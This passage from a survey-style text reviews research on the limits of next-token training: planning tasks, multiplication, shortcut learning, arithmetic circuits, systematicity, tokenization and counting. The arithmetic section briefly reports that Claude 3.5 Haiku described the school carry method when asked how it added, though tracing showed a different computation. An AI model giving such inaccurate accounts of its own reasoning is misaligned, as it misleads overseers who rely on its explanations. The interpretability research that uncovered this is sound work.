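On path-star puzzles with the original 200,000 training examples, their method solved close to 100 percent on all three shapes tested, the largest with seven arms of seven nodes. None of the competing methods, including multi-token prediction, did this on all three. But the researchers used knowledge of the puzzle to choose how many steps ahead to predict, so that the goal would be within reach of the centre. Frydenlund also argues that path-star is a poor test of new planning methods, because so much of its difficulty comes from problems specific to its setup.

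Results on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, are better evidence. Ordinary training reached 33.1 percent accuracy. Predicting one vector ahead raised this to 54.8 percent, while multi-token prediction with the same horizon reached 39.2 percent. With a horizon of eight, the two methods were almost equal, at 58.7 and 57.3 percent. Models trained without the new objective often got to the last equation with no way to reach the target and wrote a false equation.

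The benefits for ordinary text are much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version of their method averaged 59.2 percent on standard benchmarks, against 58.8 percent for next-token training, but was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Either predicting most text requires little lookahead of this kind, or these benchmarks don't measure it.

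### The middle digits of a product

Multiplication also has some output tokens that a model learns quickly and others that it may never learn. Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two factors and c₀ is the units digit of the product. Long multiplication then works as follows:

s_k = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10

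r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

Here s_k is the total for column k, r_k is the carry out of that column, and the carry into column 0 is 0. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

With four-digit factors, the product digit c₃ depends on ten of the sixteen digit products, four in its own column and six through the carries. The value ĉ_k summarises the products that matter for column k, since it determines both the digit and the carry. But ĉ_k never appears in the text, so next-token training never directly supervises it.

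Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. They wrote each number with the units digit first, so the model could work in the direction of the carries. It still got less than 1 percent of whole products right, though it got about 81 percent of individual digits right. A 12-layer model did no better. Size may matter in other setups, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95 percent.

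The researchers then trained the same small network with implicit chain of thought, a method from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. At first, each training example included the written working between the problem and the answer. After every pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The trained network got 100 percent of test products right without writing any steps. It was evidently capable of the multiplication, but ordinary training had failed to find the weights for it.

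### How the successful network multiplies

In the first layer of the successful two-layer model, heads at various positions each attend to one digit from each factor. A head's output is a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, which is enough to identify the pair and therefore its product. The residual stream keeps this information at that position. In the second layer, heads at the position where the model outputs an answer digit retrieve the pairs needed for that digit from those earlier positions. Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree.

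For c₂, the column total needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The first layer stores the first pair at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂. It stores the pairs for column 1, which affect the carry, at the position of c₀. When the model predicts c₂, the second layer attends to all three positions. (The route for a₀b₀, which matters very little here, is less clear.)

The model with ordinary training lacks this structure. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor, the model's logits for the middle answer digits often did not change when they should have. Linear probes also recovered ĉ_k much less accurately from its vectors than from the successful model's.

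In the training curves, the model learns c₀, c₁ and the leading digit c₇ almost at once, and later c₂, but it never learns c₃ to c₆. These digits are by then the only source of loss, so they continue to produce gradients, but the loss stays flat. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss.

To test this explanation, they trained a new model without any written working but with an extra loss:

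L = L_token + λ × average of (z_k − ĉ_k)²

Here z_k is a linear prediction of ĉ_k from the output of a second-layer head, averaged over two heads and all eight answer digits. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99 percent. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards, with c₅ last.

The repair works only if someone knows which intermediate value a task needs, so it is more useful for diagnosing the failure than as a general remedy. Implicit chain of thought also supplies intermediate results, at least early in training. Both experiments show that the missing supervision matters, but they don't separate the difficulty of connecting distant digits from that of discovering an unstated intermediate value. They are also weak evidence about whether a current AI system can multiply, since it can write out the steps or use a calculator.

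### Is the distance between digits the problem?

Bai and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of long-range dependencies, where an answer digit depends on digits far away in the text. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) replies that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of digits. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

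Wei lays out the multiplication of two binary numbers on a grid, with the product aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, the values move diagonally towards the first column. This keeps i + j constant, so each product reaches the right place in the answer. Carries then pass down the first column. Every operation uses only neighbouring cells.

A neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. This type of network updates every cell of a grid with the same small rule. When the network applied the rule repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits correctly in every test.

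But the grid contains all the digit products from the start, so the network never has to find the right pairs, which was the attention tree's main function. The training data also included the correct next state for many intermediate grids, which gives much more guidance than the final answer alone. The layout wasn't sufficient on its own. Transformers given the same grid learned the single-step rule perfectly, but when they had to apply it repeatedly, their accuracy fell to 0 percent beyond the training lengths.

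Wei treats the layout and the architecture as inseparable, so the transformers' failure doesn't refute the argument. But it limits what the argument explains about language models, which receive numbers as a line of tokens and so must combine distant digits, as Wei acknowledges. The result is more useful as a warning against concluding from a transformer's failure that a task is inherently hard.

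### If training reached the lowest loss

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a theoretical result more favourable to next-token prediction. It proves that minimising next-token loss in a sufficiently large network produces a model whose text is hard to distinguish from the training distribution. Given the beginning of a text and the k tokens that follow, no program of limited size can reliably detect whether those tokens came from the model or from the training distribution. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

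The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a way of improving the model. Suppose a distinguisher flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin of α. Making the flagged continuations less probable, by a factor of e^(−α) before rescaling, gives a better model whose loss per token is lower by at least

α² / 4k

For a margin of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, this correction lowers the loss by at least 0.00025. A slightly larger network can make the correction, so if no slightly larger network can lower the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists. Minimising the loss already includes any correction based on a distinguisher, so training doesn't require identifying one.

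The path-star results are consistent with this theorem, because the theorem assumes that training reaches the minimum loss for a given network size. A very simple program can detect a model that guesses, by checking whether its path ends at the goal, so a model at that minimum would not guess. On path-star, however, training stops improving while the loss on the first node is still ln 3 (for three arms), even though the network could bring it close to zero. Gradient descent may therefore fail to find the right solution even when the objective rewards it.

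The theorem is also limited to recurrent networks, which process text through a running state, so it does not cover transformers. Its bound on the network's running time grows faster than exponentially with k, so the guarantee is practical only for short windows, if at all.

### Adding reinforcement learning

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies what reinforcement learning adds after next-token training, using the task of computing the parity of a string of bits. Each bit is 1 or −1, and the parity is their product. A fraction p of the training examples included the running product after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer.

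With 50 bits and p = 0.25, the model's accuracy under greedy decoding was still 50 percent after more than 10 million examples of next-token training. Yet the model had learned to solve the problem step by step. With sampling, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and was then correct. Otherwise it guessed, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 percent.

Greedy decoding hides this ability. A worked solution starts with the first bit, so that bit is the model's most probable first token. The model can then stop, as in a short answer, or continue with the steps. Half of the short answers match the first bit by chance, so stopping has weight (1 − p)/2 and continuing has weight p. At p = 0.25, these weights are 0.375 and 0.25, so the model stops. It continues only if p is greater than 1/3, the same threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments.

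Reinforcement learning shifts this balance because worked answers are right more often. Suppose a simple version keeps only the correct answers and trains on those. All the worked answers remain but only half of the guesses, so the share of worked answers becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)/2)

This raises 0.25 to 0.4 in a single round, which is above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent after relatively few additional examples, and the answers became longer. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early, because the model hadn't yet learned the steps well enough. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of the result for a simplified linear model and observed the same behaviour in Llama models trained on mathematical problems.

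The method requires some worked examples in the next-token training data. The original path-star task has none, and the model can only guess the first node. Rewarding its correct guesses would identify the correct first node, which the training data already does.

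## When do models learn a shortcut instead of the rule?

A shortcut is a computation that gives the right outputs on the training distribution but differs from the rule developers wanted the model to learn. Because the shortcut and the rule give the same outputs on that distribution, a test can distinguish them only if it includes inputs on which their outputs differ. Researchers usually create such inputs by changing one surface feature, such as word order, and keeping the rest as similar as they can.

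Teacher forcing created the Clever Hans cheat on the path-star task, and that cheat worked on every training puzzle. Other shortcuts fail on some training examples, but too rarely for training to remove them.

### Word overlap instead of meaning

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Consider two pairs:

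The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge.

The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge.

The implication holds only in the first pair, although both premises contain the same words. A model that predicts an implication whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to detect this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. The heuristics give the wrong answer on half of its 30,000 pairs.

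The researchers trained four models, including BERT, on MNLI, a standard dataset with about 393,000 training pairs. BERT got 84 percent right on MNLI's test set. On HANS, all four models nearly always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. They were therefore almost perfect where the heuristics give the right answer and mostly scored below 10 percent where they don't. Random guessing would score 50 percent. BERT scored 0 percent on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

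Other research had found that BERT does well on subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, so an inability to make this distinction probably doesn't explain its failure on HANS. McCoy and colleagues think MNLI didn't make clear how the distinction matters for inference. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI.

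But the extra data sometimes taught a new shortcut. In one version, the researchers left out passive sentences that imply the hypothesis but kept many that don't. BERT then scored 0 percent on the omitted kind, probably because it had learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive.

People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differed from the models'. Crowd workers scored 75 percent when the right answer was yes and 77 percent when it was no, so word overlap probably didn't mislead them.

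### Why training finds the shortcut first

In the MNLI training set, word overlap gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. Suppose a model can detect only whether the words overlap. Its loss on these cases is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 2,158/2,419, or about 0.892. Each example pushes on the model's logits in proportion to the probability of the wrong answer, so at that point the total pushes are:

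towards yes: 2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 233

towards no: 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233

These cancel, and training makes no further progress until the model can distinguish the two groups. Grammar would distinguish them, but the model can get 133 of the 261 exceptions right with a second, simpler shortcut. In those 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and the shortcut treats such a negation as a contradiction. That leaves 128 exceptions, about 0.03 percent of the training set, from which the model could learn grammar.

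Shortcuts also tend to lower the loss sooner. Attention can check for a shared word in one comparison, but working out who paid whom takes several operations, which may need several layers. As in the path-star task, learning only part of this chain of operations may not lower the loss. Examples that the shortcut already gets right also do little to teach the model the full rule.

### Counting instead of keeping track

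Some shortcuts give the right answer on almost every sequence from the training distribution. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, which are machines that keep one of a limited number of states and update it with each input:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after input σ_t, and δ is the update rule. To find the parity of a string of bits, for example, an automaton needs two states, odd and even, and switches between them at every 1. A transformer that did this one step at a time would need a layer for each input.

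Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution with far fewer layers than inputs, even if it is correct on every input. They prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton using one general method, with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The method treats each input as a function that maps the automaton's old states to new ones. The network combines neighbouring functions in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. For 100 inputs this takes seven rounds, because 2⁷ is 128.

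One transformer layer is enough to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. If an attention head gives equal weight to every position so far, its output is the share of 1s. That share and the current position together determine the count of 1s, which the MLP block then maps to odd or even. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, the share is 0.75, the count is 3 and the parity is odd.

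The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 inputs. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 bits and the models saw at most a million sequences, so they can't have memorised the answers.

The parity models were less accurate when the researchers made 1s more or less common than in training, and also at unusual counts. This would be expected if the models count the 1s. An ordinary MLP block has no built-in way to compute a remainder, so it has to learn from examples which counts are odd and which are even. About 99.8 percent of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 1s, so the model sees almost no examples with a count of 80. An automaton that updates its state after each bit would avoid this problem because it doesn't need the count.

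The evidence for counting comes mainly from this pattern of errors, since Liu and colleagues didn't fully trace the computation inside their networks. The transformers also did badly on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running state, made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer trained to write down each state and favour recent positions.

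### Sentence templates instead of subject matter

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reports a more recent example, in which the shortcut is a grammatical template, a common sequence of parts of speech. A model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

That answer alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model that has memorised the link between Paris and France might say "France" after almost any sentence about Paris. For a better test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. They then asked for the same facts in a template that belonged to another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

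| Wording of the prompt | Familiar template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the template changed, which a memorised link between two names would not explain. When the template was familiar, substituting antonyms, which change the meaning, reduced accuracy no more than substituting synonyms. The model usually failed with random words, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as this one when the template changed.

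The evidence from existing models is weaker. On a sentiment task with words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent with familiar templates but only 48 percent with others, and GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent. But Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. This would put harder prompts in the other group, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these templates, and they didn't test reasoning models.

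### One sum, two paths

Arithmetic has exact rules, so researchers can compare what a network computes with those rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama 3 8B, where any number up to 1,000 is a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer.

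The researchers then looked at individual neurons, the pattern detectors inside the MLP blocks. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the model to answer correctly. They matched 91 percent of these neurons to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The prompt "226 − 68 =" fits both patterns. Many such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, which together makes it the highest.

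Ablating all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Wrong answers had more relevant neurons than right ones, but those neurons together added slightly less to the correct logit. Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might fail where too few patterns applied.

In Pythia-6.9B, these neurons already accounted for most of the arithmetic at training step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint with good accuracy. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the patterns later replaced.

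Researchers at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found that the model computes the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to the model's estimate of 92 is 95. The model has evidently memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it doesn't need to carry the 1. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so this method should sometimes produce errors of exactly ten. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method, including the carry.

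### Can small patterns add up to a rule?

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism they found a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a robust algorithm. But a set of heuristics can also be a general method if they fit together and cover every case.

Parts of Claude's addition method are quite general. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which could not happen if the model were recalling a memorised answer to "36 + 59".

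In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a complete rule in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition depends mainly on 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that block.

These neurons work with remainders. In the example that Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses to explain the research, they add 6 and 8 like this:

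| Divide by | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

A remainder of 4 after division by 10 leaves 4, 14, 24 and so on as possible answers. Other neurons track the remainders after division by 20, 50 and 100, which narrows the choice to 14. The remainder after division by 2 helps separate close numbers. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only the two neurons for odd and even, some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

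Ablating all 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Ablating all the other neurons in the block instead left accuracy at 86 percent. With one exception, the neurons the model needs for months, weekdays and hours are all among the 28. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, but together they add many pairs of numbers and serve several tasks, so it seems reasonable to call that a rule. Word overlap is different because it fails on a whole class of sentences, and BERT had no other mechanism strong enough to correct it.

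*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the same model on months and found 100 percent accuracy when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3 percent over all sums up to 96. The model often adds correctly even when it names the wrong month. When Feucht and colleagues took vectors from month questions the model had got wrong and patched them into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum in 63 percent of tests. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in converting a number such as 30 into a month.

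These results come from one model. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the remainder signals ten times stronger than normal to control the model's answer, so the signals may be only part of the mechanism.

### Patterns and steps in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can work through a solution one step at a time or imitate whole solutions from its training data. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat these as two ends of a spectrum. In their account, the important factor is how much of the earlier text the next token depends on. If it depends only on the last few tokens, a model can learn each step separately and combine the steps in new ways.

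Imagine a task with 20 stages and two possible states at each stage, where either state can lead to either of the next two. There are over a million routes through it but only 76 different steps. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if training examples are random routes, the expected number needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all routes is at most

number of steps / ε

For 95 percent of the routes in this example, that is 76/0.05, or 1,520. The number is small because a step that many routes share soon appears in the examples, and missing a step that few routes share affects only those few. In experiments with larger graphs, transformers learned to reproduce more than 95 percent of the routes after training on as little as a hundred-billionth of them.

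This worked only when the text showed the steps in a consistent form. When the researchers changed what each symbol meant from one block of the text to the next, the transformers needed many more examples, even though the underlying structure stayed the same. It was as if the same step in a different block were a new one. They had learned the transitions written in the text instead of the simpler rule behind them.

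The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions wrote the current equation after every operation, while others wrote it less often or never. The versions that wrote it often were more accurate with fewer examples, and more of their correct answers had correct steps. A version that wrote the operations but never the current equation was no more accurate than a model that answered directly.

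But following the written steps closely made it harder to recover from a wrong one. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, which the model then had to undo. When each operation had a 20 percent chance of being replaced, the version that always wrote the equation got 333 answers right, while the version that never wrote it got 473. At 30 percent, the totals were 190 and 428. Presumably the second version depended less on its written steps, so a wrong one did less harm.

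Larger models also appear to rely partly on recent steps. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B attend only to the question and the most recent tokens, which amounted to less than a tenth of the average solution's length. Both models kept at least 90 percent of their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and at least 65 percent on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

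### Would a real rule work for every sentence?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity. A system that combines symbols has it by default, because it represents John, Mary and the relation separately and can rearrange them. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to have it, and can fail as BERT does when subjects and objects are swapped.

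Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a network with the right training can meet this challenge. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages whose words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. In one language, "dax" is a disc and "dax blicket" is three of them. Given that "kiki" is a disc of another colour, the model has to infer what "kiki blicket" means.

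Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the model and disagree. It did poorly on rules slightly different from those in training. Even on problems like the training ones, it was sometimes inconsistent, and details that shouldn't matter, such as which symbols a language used, affected its answers. People in Lake and Baroni's study did the task without special training. The results show that a model can still behave unsystematically after training designed to prevent it, but this model is small and specialised, so they don't show how a large language model would do.

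Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that systematic behaviour wouldn't be enough. In a language with only four sentences, "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b", a system could store all four in a list and never make an error. But the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences. On this view, no behavioural test could settle the dispute.

Evidence from inside a network could help explain why two abilities occur together. Llama can add both numbers and hours because it uses the same neurons for both. That explains the link in one trained model, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why such links are universal in human minds. Nothing in the transformer's design requires another model to share neurons in this way.

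## What do tokenization and attention hide from the model?

Counting the letters in a word is simple, but a language model receives numbered tokens rather than letters. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. Even the largest models of the time often answered that "strawberry" has two r's instead of three.

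GPT-4's older tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Capital letters, spaces and punctuation change the split. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts 22 different tokens in a short list of such variants. The network has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

### Learning to spell from context

A model can learn some spelling from the contexts in which tokens appear. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small GPT-style model on web text, then trained a classifier to judge from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The classifier was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For GPT-J, a larger public model, the figure was 84 percent.

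Some of this knowledge comes from the link between spelling and meaning or grammar. For example, a token that behaves like a present participle probably contains a g. Sato and Sasano broke this link but kept the sentence structure by replacing each token in the training text with a fixed random string, and accuracy fell to 53.8 percent.

The tokenizer also reveals information about the letters in a token, because it splits words according to their letters. If it joins b and c before it considers c and d, it splits "abcd" into "a" and "bcd". The opposite priority gives "ab" and "cd". The letters in tokens therefore partly determine which tokens appear side by side. After training on random letters, where only the tokenizer's splits could supply information, the model still reached 58.2 percent.

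A token's full spelling becomes available to a model mostly while the model writes it out. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models with about 7 billion parameters. Writing one letter at a time, Llama 3 8B correctly spelled 94 percent of the tokens tested from its vocabulary. In three of the models, a classifier could usually read a token's first letter from its embedding, but it did worse on each later letter. A classifier was much more reliable when it used the upper layers to read the letter the model was about to write. A model that has to state a letter count immediately doesn't get to write the letters out first.

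### Is tokenization to blame for miscounted letters?

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on counting how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best, with at least one mistake in 17 percent of the words. The four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters made mistakes in 63 to 74 percent. The models made mistakes about as often on common words as on rare ones. They rarely listed a letter that wasn't in the word. Most errors involved letters that occurred more than once, and the count was usually too low.

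Models made mistakes about as often when a letter occurred twice in one token as when it occurred once in each of two tokens. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting, not tokenization. But in both cases the model has to recall letters it never received, so the comparison can't show how well it would count letters it did receive.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) found that models are worse at locating letters in a word than at counting them. Across seven models from 2024 or earlier, average accuracy was 77 percent for counting a letter, 44 percent for locating its first occurrence and 32 percent for locating its last. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with accuracy. Models tended to be less accurate at locating letters in longer tokens, but this correlation was also weak.

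Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of spelling more directly by building it into the embeddings. They averaged each token's usual embedding with a sum of vectors for its characters, which they rotated to encode each character's place in the token. They then trained two models with 918 million parameters on the same data:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
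| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

Missing information about spelling evidently causes some of the errors. But even the better model miscounted nearly three quarters of the time, so access to the letters isn't enough to count them reliably. Many larger models now answer the strawberry question correctly, although Rabe and colleagues report that recent models still get small variants of it wrong.

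### Where the tokenizer cuts a number

Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. GPT-style tokenizers cut longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

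Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed how this can interfere with addition. One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, which the tokenizer cuts like this:

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

The answer's second group, 315, depends mainly on the digits 020 and 294, which lie across two groups in each of the original numbers. Commas force the tokenizer to cut from the right, so that the groups line up:

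8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions). Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas doesn't explain the gain. The extra tokens don't explain it either, because separators that kept the original groups didn't help.

Without commas, GPT-3.5 scored only 8.25 percent when the answer was longer than both numbers. In nearly all of its errors, the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the answer's second token begins, was wrong.

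The tokenizer also determines how much a model has to work out at once. To write 578 as one token, it needs all three digits in a single pass, and training gives it one loss for the whole number. If each digit is a token, it needs only one digit per pass and gets a separate loss for each. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied the tokens for the question and the answer separately. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, with the units digit first, and averaged the five best checkpoints of each kind:

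| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% |
| Separate digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token each | Separate digits | 98.6% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues argue that how the answer is tokenized matters most, and their linear probes support this. Regardless of how the question was tokenized, probes at the equals sign could read only the units digit in models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, but all three digits in models that wrote it as a single token. The accuracy results support the claim less clearly, because splitting the question into more tokens raised accuracy from 85.3 to 98.9 percent even when the answer remained a single token.

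Tokens that cover too many digits can also prevent a model from learning how numbers are related. In an experiment on six-digit addition in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model with three-digit tokens learned the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which Llama uses to add. A model with a single token for most six-digit numbers did not learn them.

These differences make models harder to compare. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10 percent reported how the models tokenized numbers.

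### Why an average loses the total

Even if every letter had its own token, attention would still have to combine them, and attention computes averages. Take a head that looks for the word "apple" in a text of n tokens, where the word occurs c times. Its value is 1 at each "apple" and 0 everywhere else. If the head attends equally to all tokens, its output is

c × 1/n = c/n

This is the share of matching tokens, not their number. Two matches among 10 tokens and 20 among 100 both give 0.2.

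Attending more strongly to the matches doesn't help. If each match has a score of T and every other token has a score of 0, the total weight on the matches is

c e^T / (c e^T + n − c)

As T grows, this approaches 1 whether there are two matches or 20.

The network can recover the number if it also knows the length of the text, as the parity models did by combining the share of 1s with the position. Another way is to compare the matches with something that occurs exactly once. Many models begin every input with the same start token. Let n now be the number of matches, and let the head give equal scores to the start token and the matches while ignoring everything else. If the start token has a value of 1 and the matches have a value of 0, the output is

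w = 1/(n + 1)

so n = 1/w − 1. Three matches give 0.25 and four give 0.2, which an MLP block can easily tell apart. But 99 matches give 0.0100 and 100 give 0.0099.

As counts grow, rounding eventually gives neighbouring counts the same weight. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. In this format, the first neighbouring counts to share a weight are 189 and 190, whose exact weights of about 0.005263 and 0.005236 both round to 0.005249. Near 1,000, all counts from 996 to 1,003 have the same rounded weight. A real network can combine several heads and use other information about length, so it won't necessarily fail at these counts.

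### Counting with a large vocabulary

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, studied the task of counting how often the last token of a text occurs in it. They found that the difficulty depends on the size of the vocabulary, m, relative to the length of the model's vectors, d.

If the number of coordinates, d, is at least the number of distinct tokens, m, each token can have its own coordinate. Averaging over "a b c a" then gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the network can multiply the coordinate for "a" by the text's length, 4, to get the count, 2. If there are more distinct tokens than coordinates, the vectors must overlap, so each token adds to the totals of others. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2d, this method's error is at least on the order of √n for some texts of n tokens.

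A network with more tokens than coordinates can instead count copies of the last token by making it attend only to them and itself. Each of the c copies then gets a weight of 1/c, and an MLP block has to turn 1/c back into c. The width of this block provably must grow in proportion to the text's length, so a network of fixed size can count this way only in texts up to some length.

They also prove a bound for transformers in general. It covers a network with L layers and H heads per layer, whose embeddings have length at most R. K₁ limits how much the value matrices can stretch a vector, and K₂ limits how strongly an MLP block's output can respond to a change in its input. For some text of N + 1 tokens, the error is at least

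N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)^L R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

The proof uses the two tokens, x and y, whose embeddings are closest. One text has N copies of x followed by another x, and the other has N copies of y followed by x. The correct counts of x differ by N, but the inputs are nearly the same. If the network can't respond strongly to small differences, it gives similar answers to both texts, so at least one answer must be wrong by about N/2.

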